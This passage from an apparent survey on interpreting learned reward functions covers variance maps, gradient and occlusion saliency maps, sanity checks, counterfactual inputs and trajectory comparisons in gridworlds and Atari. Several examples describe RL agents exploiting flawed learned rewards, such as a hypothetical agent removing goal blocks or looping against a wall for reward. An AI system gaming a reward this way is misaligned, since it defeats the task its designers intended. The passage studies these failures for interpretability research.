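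To estimate how much the reward could vary, which a visit count doesn't show, one can train several networks from different seeds, shift their rewards to the same mean over the well-visited cells and plot the standard deviation in each cell. In the locked-room example, five runs with b at −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.4 would have a standard deviation of about 1 throughout the room and 0 in the corridor.

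Bayesian IRL produces a spread of rewards without retraining. It starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it according to how well each reward explains the demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the remaining uncertainty shows where there are too few demonstrations to say anything about the reward, and can guide the collection of more.

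Baur and colleagues show the mean and uncertainty of the reward together in 10 × 10 maps. Each cell contains a square whose colour gives the mean reward and whose size is |1 − variance|. The prior variance is 1, so the square should have size zero where the model has learned nothing. But a variance of 1.5 gives the same size as 0.5, so a cell whose reward is less certain than under the prior can look well supported.

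The maps compare what the model learns from 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons between pairs of path segments, 128 ratings, or all of these together. The demonstrations give confident reward estimates along the expert's paths but leave large regions undetermined. Comparisons cover more of the grid, but the model can then assign high rewards to frequently visited cells on the way to the goal. Ratings reliably identify the goal but give little information about the cells around it. The map learned from all three is close to the true reward.

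Part of the difference is the amount of data. Each comparison uses two 10-step segments from a policy that moves at random, so 256 comparisons contain 5,120 steps, an average of about 51 per cell. Two direct walks across the grid visit fewer than 40 cells.

Uncertainty about rewards can change what an agent should do, so a map of the mean reward alone may not predict its route. In a gridworld from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tile with an unknown reward lies on the shortest route to the goal. Planning with the mean reward gives a value of 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going round, so the agent crosses. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

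A variance map can also show randomness in the reward itself. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of two goals in a 5 × 5 grid gives a random reward, and the variance map is meant to show that randomness. More demonstrations would make the estimate of this variance more accurate but wouldn't reduce the variance to zero. The caption should make clear which kind of variance the map shows.

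### What a spread can miss

A map of the variance in each cell's reward hides how the rewards are related. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines a nine-cell grid with an obstacle, where the expert heads for a terminal corner. The expert may do this because the corner has a positive reward or because the other cells have negative ones. The individual rewards are therefore uncertain, but the obstacle almost certainly has a lower reward than the two cells below it. Plotting several complete reward maps drawn from the posterior would show this.

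A more serious problem is that all the models can give the same wrong rewards. Suppose the five locked-room networks had been trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty would shrink b towards zero in every run, so the standard deviation in the room would vanish. All five networks would then give the room the same rewards as the corridor below it, even if the real room had a hole in the floor. Their rewards would match because the networks share a penalty and a formula, although none of them was trained on data from the room.

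The uncertainty estimate may also be an extrapolation. Baur and colleagues use a network that outputs both the mean and the variance, and their algorithm pulls these towards the prior only for the transitions in its training batches. Nothing forces the variance back to the prior value of 1 in a cell that appears in no batch. Their demonstration maps show large uncertain regions, but the training doesn't guarantee them. Hatching based on visit counts avoids this because it doesn't depend on the network.

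If the model of the expert is wrong, every member of an ensemble can learn the wrong rewards, even in cells the demonstrations visit often. Baur and colleagues tested this by generating demonstrations from an almost random expert while using a model that assumed the expert was nearly optimal. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is one trained on the true reward, the score of the policy learned from demonstrations alone fell from 95.0 to 9.9 on one grid and from 80.4 to 15.0 on another. Adding comparisons, ratings and stop signals, in which a supervisor interrupts bad behaviour, raised the scores with faulty demonstrations to 50.0 and 38.1. They don't report how the variances changed, but a model that treats random moves as deliberate choices would probably not become less certain.

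## Saliency maps over image observations

Heatmaps are impractical for reward networks that take images as input, so researchers use saliency maps instead. They usually compute these from the gradient of the reward or by blurring one part of the image at a time.

### The gradient at each pixel

For a reward network R(s, a, s'), the gradient map shows the derivative of R with respect to the brightness of each pixel in s and s'. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. If a pixel has a derivative of 2, brightening it by 0.01 raises the predicted reward by about 0.02. If the derivative is −2, the same change lowers the predicted reward by about 0.02.

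The sign of the derivative shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the reward, not whether the object there is good or bad. Brightening a dark ball on a light background partly erases it, so a negative derivative there means that the ball raises the reward. Michaud and colleagues plot only the magnitude in their gridworld maps, which hides the sign.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss an important pixel. Suppose the reward is 1/(1 + exp(5 − 10x)), where x is the brightness of a goal pixel between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the derivative is 2.5. At x = 1 the reward has levelled off at 0.993, which is called saturation, and the derivative is only 0.07. The goal is then nearly invisible on the map, even though turning the pixel black would lower the reward by 0.987. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over a series of images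 that runs from a baseline, usually black, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which gives 0.987 here.

### Blurring one region at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred small areas of the screen to find which parts mattered to agents playing Atari video games. They had found gradient maps hard to interpret, because a gradient can point towards images that would never occur in the game. A local blur has a clear meaning because it makes the position of whatever is there less certain.

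Their method, which Michaud and colleagues apply to rewards, works as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy of the whole image.
2. Choose a centre and replace the pixels around it with a mixture of the original and the blurred copy. The blurred share is largest at the centre and falls off with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Run the network on the new image and record how much its output changes.
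4. Repeat for other centres and enlarge the resulting grid of numbers to the size of the image.

Greydanus and colleagues centred a blur on every fifth pixel in each direction. On their 80 × 80 images, that takes 256 blurred versions instead of 6,400. Their saliency score is half the squared change in output, so it has no sign. Squaring also exaggerates contrast, so a region that changes the reward by 0.6 scores nine times as high as one that changes it by 0.2. The plain occlusion maps in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) keep the sign by subtracting the output for the altered image from the original output.

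Michaud and colleagues recommend choosing between gradient and occlusion maps based on the size of the relevant features. They used gradients for their gridworld, where a single pixel can be the goal, and occlusion for Atari, where objects are blocks of pixels and changing one pixel may have no effect. The 5-pixel spread described above would affect much of an 11 × 11 gridworld.

Occlusion can miss parts of the image that affect the reward. Blurring the inside of a large, evenly coloured area leaves it unchanged, so the map is dark there even if the reward depends on its colour. Occlusion can also miss duplicated information. If the network gives a reward of 1 when either of two lights is on, and both are on, blurring one doesn't change the reward, so neither appears on the map.

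Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps by planting a known cue. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most probable action, then trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Watching the agents play did not reveal which ones relied on the hints, but the maps showed this clearly in all three games. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind, 35.5% judged the control agent's strategy more robust. After they also saw the saliency maps, 58.1% did. This is good evidence that occlusion can find a single decisive cue, although the test used policies rather than reward functions.

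### How shaping changes the map

Both kinds of map are also sensitive to potential shaping. (The derivation and examples below are original and don't come from the papers discussed here.) Differentiating the shaped reward r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives

∂r'/∂s' = ∂r/∂s' + γ∇Φ(s')

∂r'/∂s = ∂r/∂s − ∇Φ(s).

Suppose the true reward is the brightness of a goal pixel in s', so its gradient is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. Now let Φ be 10 times the brightness of a pixel in a passing cloud, with γ = 0.9. The cloud pixel then has a gradient of 9 in s' and −10 in s, so it dominates the map and the goal appears at a tenth of full strength, although the optimal policy is unchanged.

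Shaping can also hide a pixel that matters. If Φ is minus the goal pixel's brightness divided by 0.9, the gradient at that pixel becomes 1 − 1 = 0 in s' and 1.11 in s. The agent then receives a shaped reward of 1.11 one step after it reaches the goal, which equals 1 after discounting.

Occlusion maps have the same problem, because blurring a region of s' changes the shaped reward by the change in r plus γ times the change in Φ.

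A signed gradient map can help identify shaping. If Φ has the same slope in both states, shaping gives a pixel gradients of opposite sign in s' and s, and the one in s' is γ times the size of the one in s. But this pattern is easy to misread. If the cloud's gradients were 10 and −10 instead of 9 and −10, the map would look almost the same, yet the reward would contain a real bonus for a bright cloud, as large as the one for the goal.

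Giving the network only s' doesn't fully prevent this on Atari. The observation s' is a stack of four frames, and three of them also belong to s. The network can therefore multiply a potential for the newest frame by γ and subtract the potential for the previous frame.

### The ball and the score display

Shaping was probably not a problem in Michaud and colleagues' Atari study, because they didn't use IRL. They trained convolutional networks by regression, fitting the output directly to the true reward of each transition from an expert policy. The reward was 1 if the agent scored a point and 0 otherwise. Learning from true rewards should be easier than learning from noisy human data, which makes any faults more notable.

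In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the most salient region was usually the ball. This makes sense because the player is about to score when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most salient region was the score display.

Seaquest and Breakout both display a score, but they update it at different times. In Seaquest, the new score is already visible in s', so the network can predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step after giving the reward, which is too late for the network to use.

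Michaud and colleagues then removed the score and reran the same networks. The Breakout network still gave 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. The saliency maps had correctly indicated which network would be affected.

They did not indicate how well an agent would learn. The table gives the true return of policies trained for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on either the true or the learned reward. All the learned rewards come from networks trained with the score visible.

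| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the score cut the return from training on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although only the Seaquest network's output had become noisy. The table gives no spread across runs, so these percentages are uncertain. With the true reward, removing the score still lowered the Breakout return by 28%, though a player hardly needs the score to hit the ball, so much of the variation may come from the RL training.

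The first row also shows that a sensible saliency map doesn't guarantee a reward that works for training. The learned Breakout reward depended on the ball and was accurate on the recordings that Michaud and colleagues plotted, but training on it gave only 39% of the return from training on the true reward. One possible reason is that the network learned from expert play, while a new agent starts by playing badly and may reach situations missing from the network's training data.

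Michaud and colleagues call saliency maps *conservative* because the maps flag important changes in the reward along with many that don't affect the policy. That term covers false alarms, but saturation and duplicated cues can also make the maps miss important changes. Their paper warns that these methods could create a false sense of security, and it recommends removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari.

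### Earlier maps of learned rewards

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) had already masked the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't simply learn to use the score. In some games they also masked other displays, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

Their appendix also contains saliency maps of the learned rewards, which they call attention maps. Michaud and colleagues were therefore mistaken in believing that they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They cite this paper for its learning method. Their contribution was to test what the maps suggested by changing the inputs and retraining agents.

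Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, trains a reward network on ranked demonstrations so that higher-ranked ones get a higher total predicted reward. To make a saliency map, they slid a 3 × 3 square in the game's background colour over each of the four frames in an observation, one pixel at a time, and recorded the absolute change in predicted reward. Each pixel's saliency is the sum of the changes from all the squares that covered it. They made these maps for the observations with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

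The table shows some of these maps next to the true scores. The last column gives the best score from three training runs, where each run's score is an average over 30 trials.

| Game | Most salient regions | Best demonstration | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | bricks, with less on the ball and paddle | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | cars, sides of the road, odometer | 84 | 586.8 |
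| Pong | ball, with less on the paddles | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | stairs, with no clear meaning | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Hero | the player's character, walls, an explosion | 13,235 | 0 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that the networks seem to be learning relevant features, but how sensible a map looks is a poor guide to how well the reward works. The Hero map sensibly marks the character and the obstacles, yet the agent never scored. In Q*bert, where the map is hard to interpret, the agent scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It used a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that none of the demonstrations contained.

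In Pong, the map shows that the reward depends on the ball, but not which ball movements increase it. Brown and colleagues found by other means that the reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

Like the Seaquest score, the odometer in the racing game Enduro measures progress directly. It remained visible after Brown and colleagues masked the lower half of the dashboard. The agent still did well, but the saliency map revealed a shortcut that the masking had missed.

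T-REX's Breakout maps also differ from Michaud and colleagues', highlighting the bricks most rather than the ball. The training targets can explain this. A network trained by regression has to detect when a point is scored, which depends on the ball. T-REX trains its network to compare two stretches of play, and by design the stretch from the better game tends to come later in its game. The network can therefore rank them by the number of bricks left, which is a good measure of progress through the game. The two sets of maps can both be correct for their own networks.

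### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it depends little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using image classifiers.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

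Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, also failed. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all.

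When the network's weights were randomized, the signs of the integrated gradients values quickly became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible. This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. On a black background the input is zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient is, and the map traces the object even if the network is random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates the problem with an image of a handwritten zero. Most methods gave similar maps for it whether the network had been trained on true or random labels.

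This may help explain why Michaud and colleagues also had poor results with integrated gradients, Guided GradCAM, DeepLift and Shapley values. They give no further details. Guided GradCAM had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, and DeepLift, like integrated gradients, approximates the product of input and gradient. Shapley values need a different explanation because they average a pixel's effect over many combinations of the other pixels. One possible explanation is the amount of computation required, since an Atari observation has 28,224 inputs.

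Failing the tests isn't always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the weight test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both guided and ordinary backpropagation marked the right object and passed.

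The two tests can reject a method that ignores the network, but passing them doesn't show that a map marks the right pixels. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and drew the resulting noise would pass both, because its picture would change with the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test occlusion maps. These maps depend on the network's output, but a blur changes the image only where there is contrast, so even a random network's map tends to follow the visible objects. Anyone using occlusion on a reward network should therefore show the map from a randomised copy of the network beside the original map. The label test is just as simple for a network trained by regression, and involves shuffling the rewards among the transitions and retraining.

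Adebayo and colleagues check that a saliency map changes when the network has learned something different. Reward maps need an additional test that classifier maps don't. A map meant to explain what a reward encourages should stay the same when someone adds potential shaping to the reward. Gradient and occlusion maps both fail this test in the cloud example.

### Following saliency through training

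Saliency maps are still widely used to explain RL agents. In a survey, Saulières finds that most methods that explain an agent's decision by the importance of its inputs use saliency maps, although these work only for image states. Checks on explanations are less common. Of the survey's 238 papers on explaining RL agents, 55 compared their explanations with another method's, and 55 ran a user study.

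Atrey and colleagues (2020) criticised saliency analysis for depending on how a person reads a single picture. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this dependence in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They label the objects in a fixed set of 50 images and add up the saliency within each object, repeating this throughout training to get a curve for each object. Because the images stay the same, any change in a curve must come from the network's weights.

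They applied this to four RL algorithms on Breakout, with ten agents each. Late in training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-functions, but only about 20% with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely and left the A2C and PPO agents nearly unaffected. Changing the colour of the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

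The comparison between agents is more informative than the percentages. Bricks cover many more pixels than the ball, so their total can be large even if each pixel matters little. The main results held up under three other saliency methods, including gradients and blurring. However, the link between saliency and failure is based on only four algorithms, which also differ in other ways.

The same calculation would work for a reward network. In Seaquest, for example, it could show when in training the score display begins to dominate. Shaping would still distort the total, because it distorts the pixel values being added up.

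Saliency maps of a policy can't replace maps of its reward. In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that earned no reward. The trained agents' saliency maps still gave it some weight, and in trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it sometimes went for the unrewarded one. A researcher with only the policy's maps could have concluded that the second ball was part of the reward.

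## Testing a reading with altered inputs

A saliency map shows which pixels a reward network responds to, but many rules could produce the same map. To find out which rule the network follows, a researcher can change an input and check whether the predicted reward changes as expected. The altered input is called counterfactual because it shows something that did not happen and perhaps never could.

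The reading has to be precise enough to be wrong. "The network pays attention to the goal" fits almost any result, whereas "the network outputs 1 if the agent is on the goal and 0 otherwise" predicts a number for every image. The test then has four steps:

1. Write the reading as a rule that gives a reward for any input.
2. Write down at least one rival rule that fits the same picture and the same training data.
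3. Construct an input for which the rules give different rewards.
4. Run the network on it and compare its output with each prediction.

Michaud and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses from saliency maps and testing them with counterfactual inputs. These inputs take longer to make than the maps because someone has to design each one for a particular hypothesis.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

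Michaud and colleagues' clearest example is a gridworld called CoinFlipGoal, where an agent walks to a goal block. Each observation is an 11 × 11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal block and 0 otherwise. As in their Atari study, they trained a network by regression to predict the true rewards of an expert's transitions from the images before and after each move, s and s'.

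The environment's code finds the goal in s and checks whether the agent covers it in s'. A network that did the same would depend on both images, but the gradient map was far stronger in s' than in s. This surprised Michaud and colleagues, because s' alone doesn't show a goal that the agent is covering. They conjectured that the network had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s', and 1 otherwise. This rule works in CoinFlipGoal because there is only one goal and the agent hides it by stepping onto it.

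They then built three transitions by hand for which the two rules disagree. They report the network's outputs only approximately.

| Altered transition | True reward | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Goals in both corners, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | clearly negative |

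The first two results fit the conjecture and contradict the true rule. The second also rules out a reward for standing in either corner, an alternative that Michaud and colleagues don't discuss. That rule depends only on s' too, and an expert who always heads for the right corner would provide little or no data against it. But it predicts a reward of 1 for the transition with two goals, and the network's output was about 0.

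The third result doesn't fit the conjecture, which predicts 0. Michaud and colleagues therefore describe the network as penalising visible goals rather than rewarding their absence. The simplest such rule, 1 minus the number of visible goals, matches all three rows. But it predicts −1 for an image with two visible goals, and in their next experiment the output for such images was only slightly negative. So the tests show what the network responds to, but they don't give an exact formula.

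They also don't show whether the network detects goal blocks or just adds up pixel values. Adding a block in another shade of grey would help decide this, because a goal detector should not respond to it.

### Wrong values, good policy

The next experiment tested the same network in TwoGoals, a gridworld with a goal in each corner and a reward of 1 for reaching either. The network now gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values everywhere else. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, in both TwoGoals and CoinFlipGoal, even though its outputs in TwoGoals looked like a failure.

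This is because reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. Suppose the learned reward was 0 at a goal and −0.1 elsewhere. Multiplying it by 10 and adding 1 gives the true reward. This rescaling doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length. If episodes end at the goal, the penalty of 0.1 per step correctly pushes the agent to get there quickly.

Conversely, Michaud and colleagues point out that swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the output only slightly, yet it substantially changes the policy. Testing an altered input can therefore refute a claim about the rule the network computes, but it can't show by itself that an agent trained on the network will misbehave.

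The learned reward happened to work in TwoGoals, but it would fail in a world that Michaud and colleagues imagine, where touching a certain object removes all the goal blocks. With two goals on the board, reaching one earns about 0 under the learned reward, while every step after removing both earns about 1. The agent would therefore go for the object and collect a true return of 0. Nobody trained an agent in this world, but the first altered transition supports the prediction, since it shows that the network gives a reward close to 1 when there is no goal.

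### Saliency claims about Atari agents

Tests like these are rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers on deep RL and found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 interpreted the salient regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with additional experimental evidence.

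One of the three concerned the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. The saliency maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent went past the pellet and continued its usual moves. By contrast, Atrey and colleagues point out that it's unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent in Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

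They suggest writing such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, *so* the agent has learned a certain representation, *which results in* a certain behaviour. To test a claim, they change the state of the game rather than the finished picture. They use Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher move objects or rewrite the score and then draws the screen as usual. An alteration should leave the concept in the claim intact, because otherwise a change in saliency could have several causes. For example, moving a whole row of bricks sideways preserves a gap in the row.

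Atrey and colleagues tested three readings, using agents trained with the RL algorithm A2C and three kinds of saliency map.

The first was a popular claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim at "tunnels", the gaps through which the ball can get behind the bricks. The tunnel was highly salient. If the reading were right, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but this did not restore the pattern. The saliency depended at least partly on the tunnel's position.

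The second reading came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the score display was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, often because it died early, but the saliency of the display stayed much the same. The map correctly showed that the display mattered to the agent, but not how much a given change would hurt its play, since the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward never exceeded 0.29 for any saliency method.

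The third reading was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they get closer. Maps made by blurring showed some sign of this in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The weak pattern in ordinary play may have come from something else that tends to happen when an enemy is near.

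The tests supported none of the three readings as stated. This shows that a reading can look obvious and still fail, but it doesn't show how often saliency readings fail, because Atrey and colleagues picked hypotheses about unusual, interesting or popular behaviour. They conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining.

These agents were policies, so the results don't carry over directly to reward networks. The procedure does, and it should be easier to apply because a reward network scores a single transition, whereas a changed move in Amidar affects everything afterwards. In a simulator, the game's rules also determine the correct reward for the altered transition, while the correct action after the bricks have moved may be hard to identify.

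In a reward test, the alteration has to be consistent between s and s', and across all the frames in each. If a researcher moves the ball only in the last frame, it appears to jump, and the network may be responding to the ball's apparent speed instead of its position.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Potential shaping can make tests with altered transitions misleading, as it does saliency maps. In the earlier cloud example, brightening the cloud pixel by 0.1 in s' alone raises the shaped reward by 0.9, which looks like a strong preference for bright clouds. But if the cloud is 0.1 brighter at every step of an endless task, the total discounted reward falls by 1 whatever the agent does, so its choices stay the same. This is a reason to compare the rewards of whole courses of action as well as single transitions.

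Saulières describes a group of methods that explain an agent by comparing what it did with an alternative sequence of actions, often by the rewards each obtains. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses this kind of comparison to explain the reward function itself. It shows two short pieces of behaviour that start in the same state, with the average reward per step that the learned reward function gives each. In its illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. From this, a user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. The user can't tell from this pair which guess is right, but might be able to after seeing another.

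The method was tested in a gridworld that represents a burning building. The true reward is 10 for each of seven people rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. AIRL learned a reward from 1,000 expert trajectories, and a policy trained on that reward produced the original behaviour.

Wehner and colleagues generate the alternatives in two ways. *Deviate and Continue* starts from a state in the original trajectory, takes three actions that lead somewhere different, and then follows the policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. *Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization* adapts a search method used in game-playing programs. It builds the alternative one action at a time, tries random continuations of each candidate action, and keeps the action whose continuations lead to the best explanations. Both methods repeat this from every state in the original trajectory and return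 the best pair they find.

"Best" means the highest weighted sum of six criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | a large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two pieces |
| Diversity | a length, starting time and direction of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
| State importance | a starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
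| Realisticness | a higher average reward for the alternative than for the original |
| Sparsity | short pieces |

Wehner and colleagues use the measure of realisticness to find alternatives that an agent trained on the learned reward might plausibly produce. Such an agent seeks high rewards, so the measure favours behaviour the reward function encourages, whether or not it resembles the expert's.

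These criteria conflict. For example, two very similar pieces of behaviour seldom receive very different rewards. To choose the weights, Wehner and colleagues tried 30 random sets and kept the one whose explanations helped an observer learn the most. That set gave nearly full weight to validity and proximity, and much less to realisticness.

The observer was a small neural network, not a person. It received 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved or the distance to the extinguisher, and learned to predict the average rewards and the difference between them. Wehner and colleagues then compared its predictions for new pairs with the actual outputs of the learned reward function. Pairs from the Monte Carlo search worked best, followed by those from Deviate and Continue, and both worked much better than randomly generated pairs. However, the correlations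 did not exceed 0.60, which corresponds to 36% of the variance. When a linear model replaced the neural network, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4, and the linear model learned more from Deviate and Continue than from the search.

Wehner and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples, that the features left out relevant details, or that the pairs didn't cover enough situations. They also found that the learned reward was noisy, often giving different rewards in apparently similar situations. In that case, a low correlation is partly due to the reward rather than the explanations, since there may be no simple rule to discover.

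The experiment shows that the choice of pairs matters. No observer learned from the same amount of ordinary, unpaired behaviour, so the experiment can't show how much pairing itself helps. It also covers only one learned reward in one environment.

The method also doesn't remove shaping completely. The pieces start in the same state but usually end in different ones, so the potentials of the end states don't cancel. With little discounting, shaping changes the difference between the two averages by the gap between those potentials divided by the number of steps. The pairs from the Monte Carlo search averaged fewer than three steps. If the potentials differ by 6 and the pieces are three steps long, shaping alone accounts for a difference of 2, which is as large as the difference between the two cars. Longer pieces would reduce this effect, but the sparsity criterion favours short ones.

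For reward functions, it is still an open question whether such pairs help people. For policies, Amitai et al. showed participants the outcome of an agent's action beside the outcome of an alternative in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Combining this comparison with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward into meaningful types significantly improved participants' performance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes counterfactual methods in RL as limited to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

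### Inputs the network was never trained on

The main objection to altered inputs is that they may lie outside the training data. No training image in CoinFlipGoal contained two goals, and the goal was hidden only when the agent was covering it. Regression did not determine what the network should output for the altered images, just as nothing in training fixed the rewards in the locked room. An odd output might then show only that the network extrapolates badly, not that it has learned the wrong goal. Atrey and colleagues make a related criticism of saliency maps, which often depend on blurred or greyed-out images that the game could never produce.

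One reply is that the agent may also encounter inputs outside the training data once it is deployed. An agent trained on the network receives whatever reward the network outputs, whether that number reflects a wrong goal or an extrapolation error. RL also makes some of these errors more likely to matter because it searches for high rewards, so if a state with a falsely high reward is reachable, training may well lead the agent there. The object that removes the goals is an example.

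For CoinFlipGoal there is a second reply. Michaud and colleagues based their conjecture on gradients for ordinary transitions, and it correctly predicted the outputs for the first two altered ones. This would be a surprising coincidence if those outputs were arbitrary. The objection is stronger for the image with many goals, which is furthest from the training data and is where the prediction failed.

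Still, the distinction matters for anyone trying to repair the reward. Comparing networks trained from different seeds can help make it, as it does for unvisited cells in a heatmap. If their outputs for the altered input disagree widely, the training data probably didn't determine what the output should be.

Keeping the alterations as realistic as the question allows also helps. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game, which ensures that the game could draw the resulting picture, although normal play might never lead to it. Wehner and colleagues change only the agent's actions, so every state in the altered sequence is reachable. This requires an environment that the researcher can reset to an earlier state, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

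Where neither is possible, a learned model can generate the altered inputs. Olson and colleagues looked for minimal changes to Atari images that alter an agent's action, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Atrey and colleagues report that Olson's team produced these images with a generative network. The method in DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* combines a generative model of starting states with a model of how the environment responds to actions. Both models are trained on existing data, such as random trajectories or safe demonstrations. How realistic the results are depends on these models, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

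However, realistic inputs cannot distinguish between rules that give the same reward in every situation that normally occurs. In CoinFlipGoal, the goal is hidden exactly when the agent reaches it, whatever actions the agent takes, so comparing realistic trajectories would never have revealed that the network had learned the wrong rule. The same is true of the car whose brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes. To find out whether the reward depends on the braking or the light, someone has to cover the light or switch it on by itself.

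Such inputs can also help correct the reward. In DeepMind's method, a user labels the hypothetical behaviours with rewards, and the reward network trains on those labels before any agent uses it. For CoinFlipGoal, this would mean adding images without a goal, labelled 0, and images with two goals, labelled 1 when the agent reaches either. The rule "no goal visible" would no longer fit the training data.

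## Measuring a learned reward against the true one, and retraining on it

Altering an input tests one interpretation at a time, and someone has to think of each test. An experimenter who knows the true reward can check more broadly by calculating a distance between the learned reward and the true one, or by training a new agent on the learned reward and seeing how well it does the real task.

### Why a plain correlation fails

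The simplest way to compare two rewards is to calculate their correlation over the same transitions. In the four-cell corridor, over the six possible moves, the true reward has a correlation of only 0.41 with the version shaped with V* and 0.16 with the version that has a false goal in cell 1. The two shaped versions have a correlation of −0.54. All three rewards have the same optimal policy, so a low correlation doesn't imply that the optimal policies differ. Comparing heatmaps by eye fails in the same way, because a reader looks for bright cells in the same places.

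A high correlation can also mislead. Suppose a learned reward matches the true one on five of the six moves but gives 0.12 for bumping into the wall in cell 1. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.99. But bumping into the wall forever is worth 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2, while walking to the goal from cell 1 is worth 0.81, so an agent trained on the learned reward never reaches the goal if it starts in cell 1 or 2.

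Correlating the total rewards of whole episodes, as Garg and colleagues did for IQ-Learn, removes most of the shaping, but only if every episode starts in the same state. Otherwise the potential of the starting state adds a different amount to each total. Gleave and colleagues show this on a task where an agent moves along a line towards the origin. A sparse reward and a shaped version of it were 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, although they are equivalent.

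### EPIC removes the shaping first

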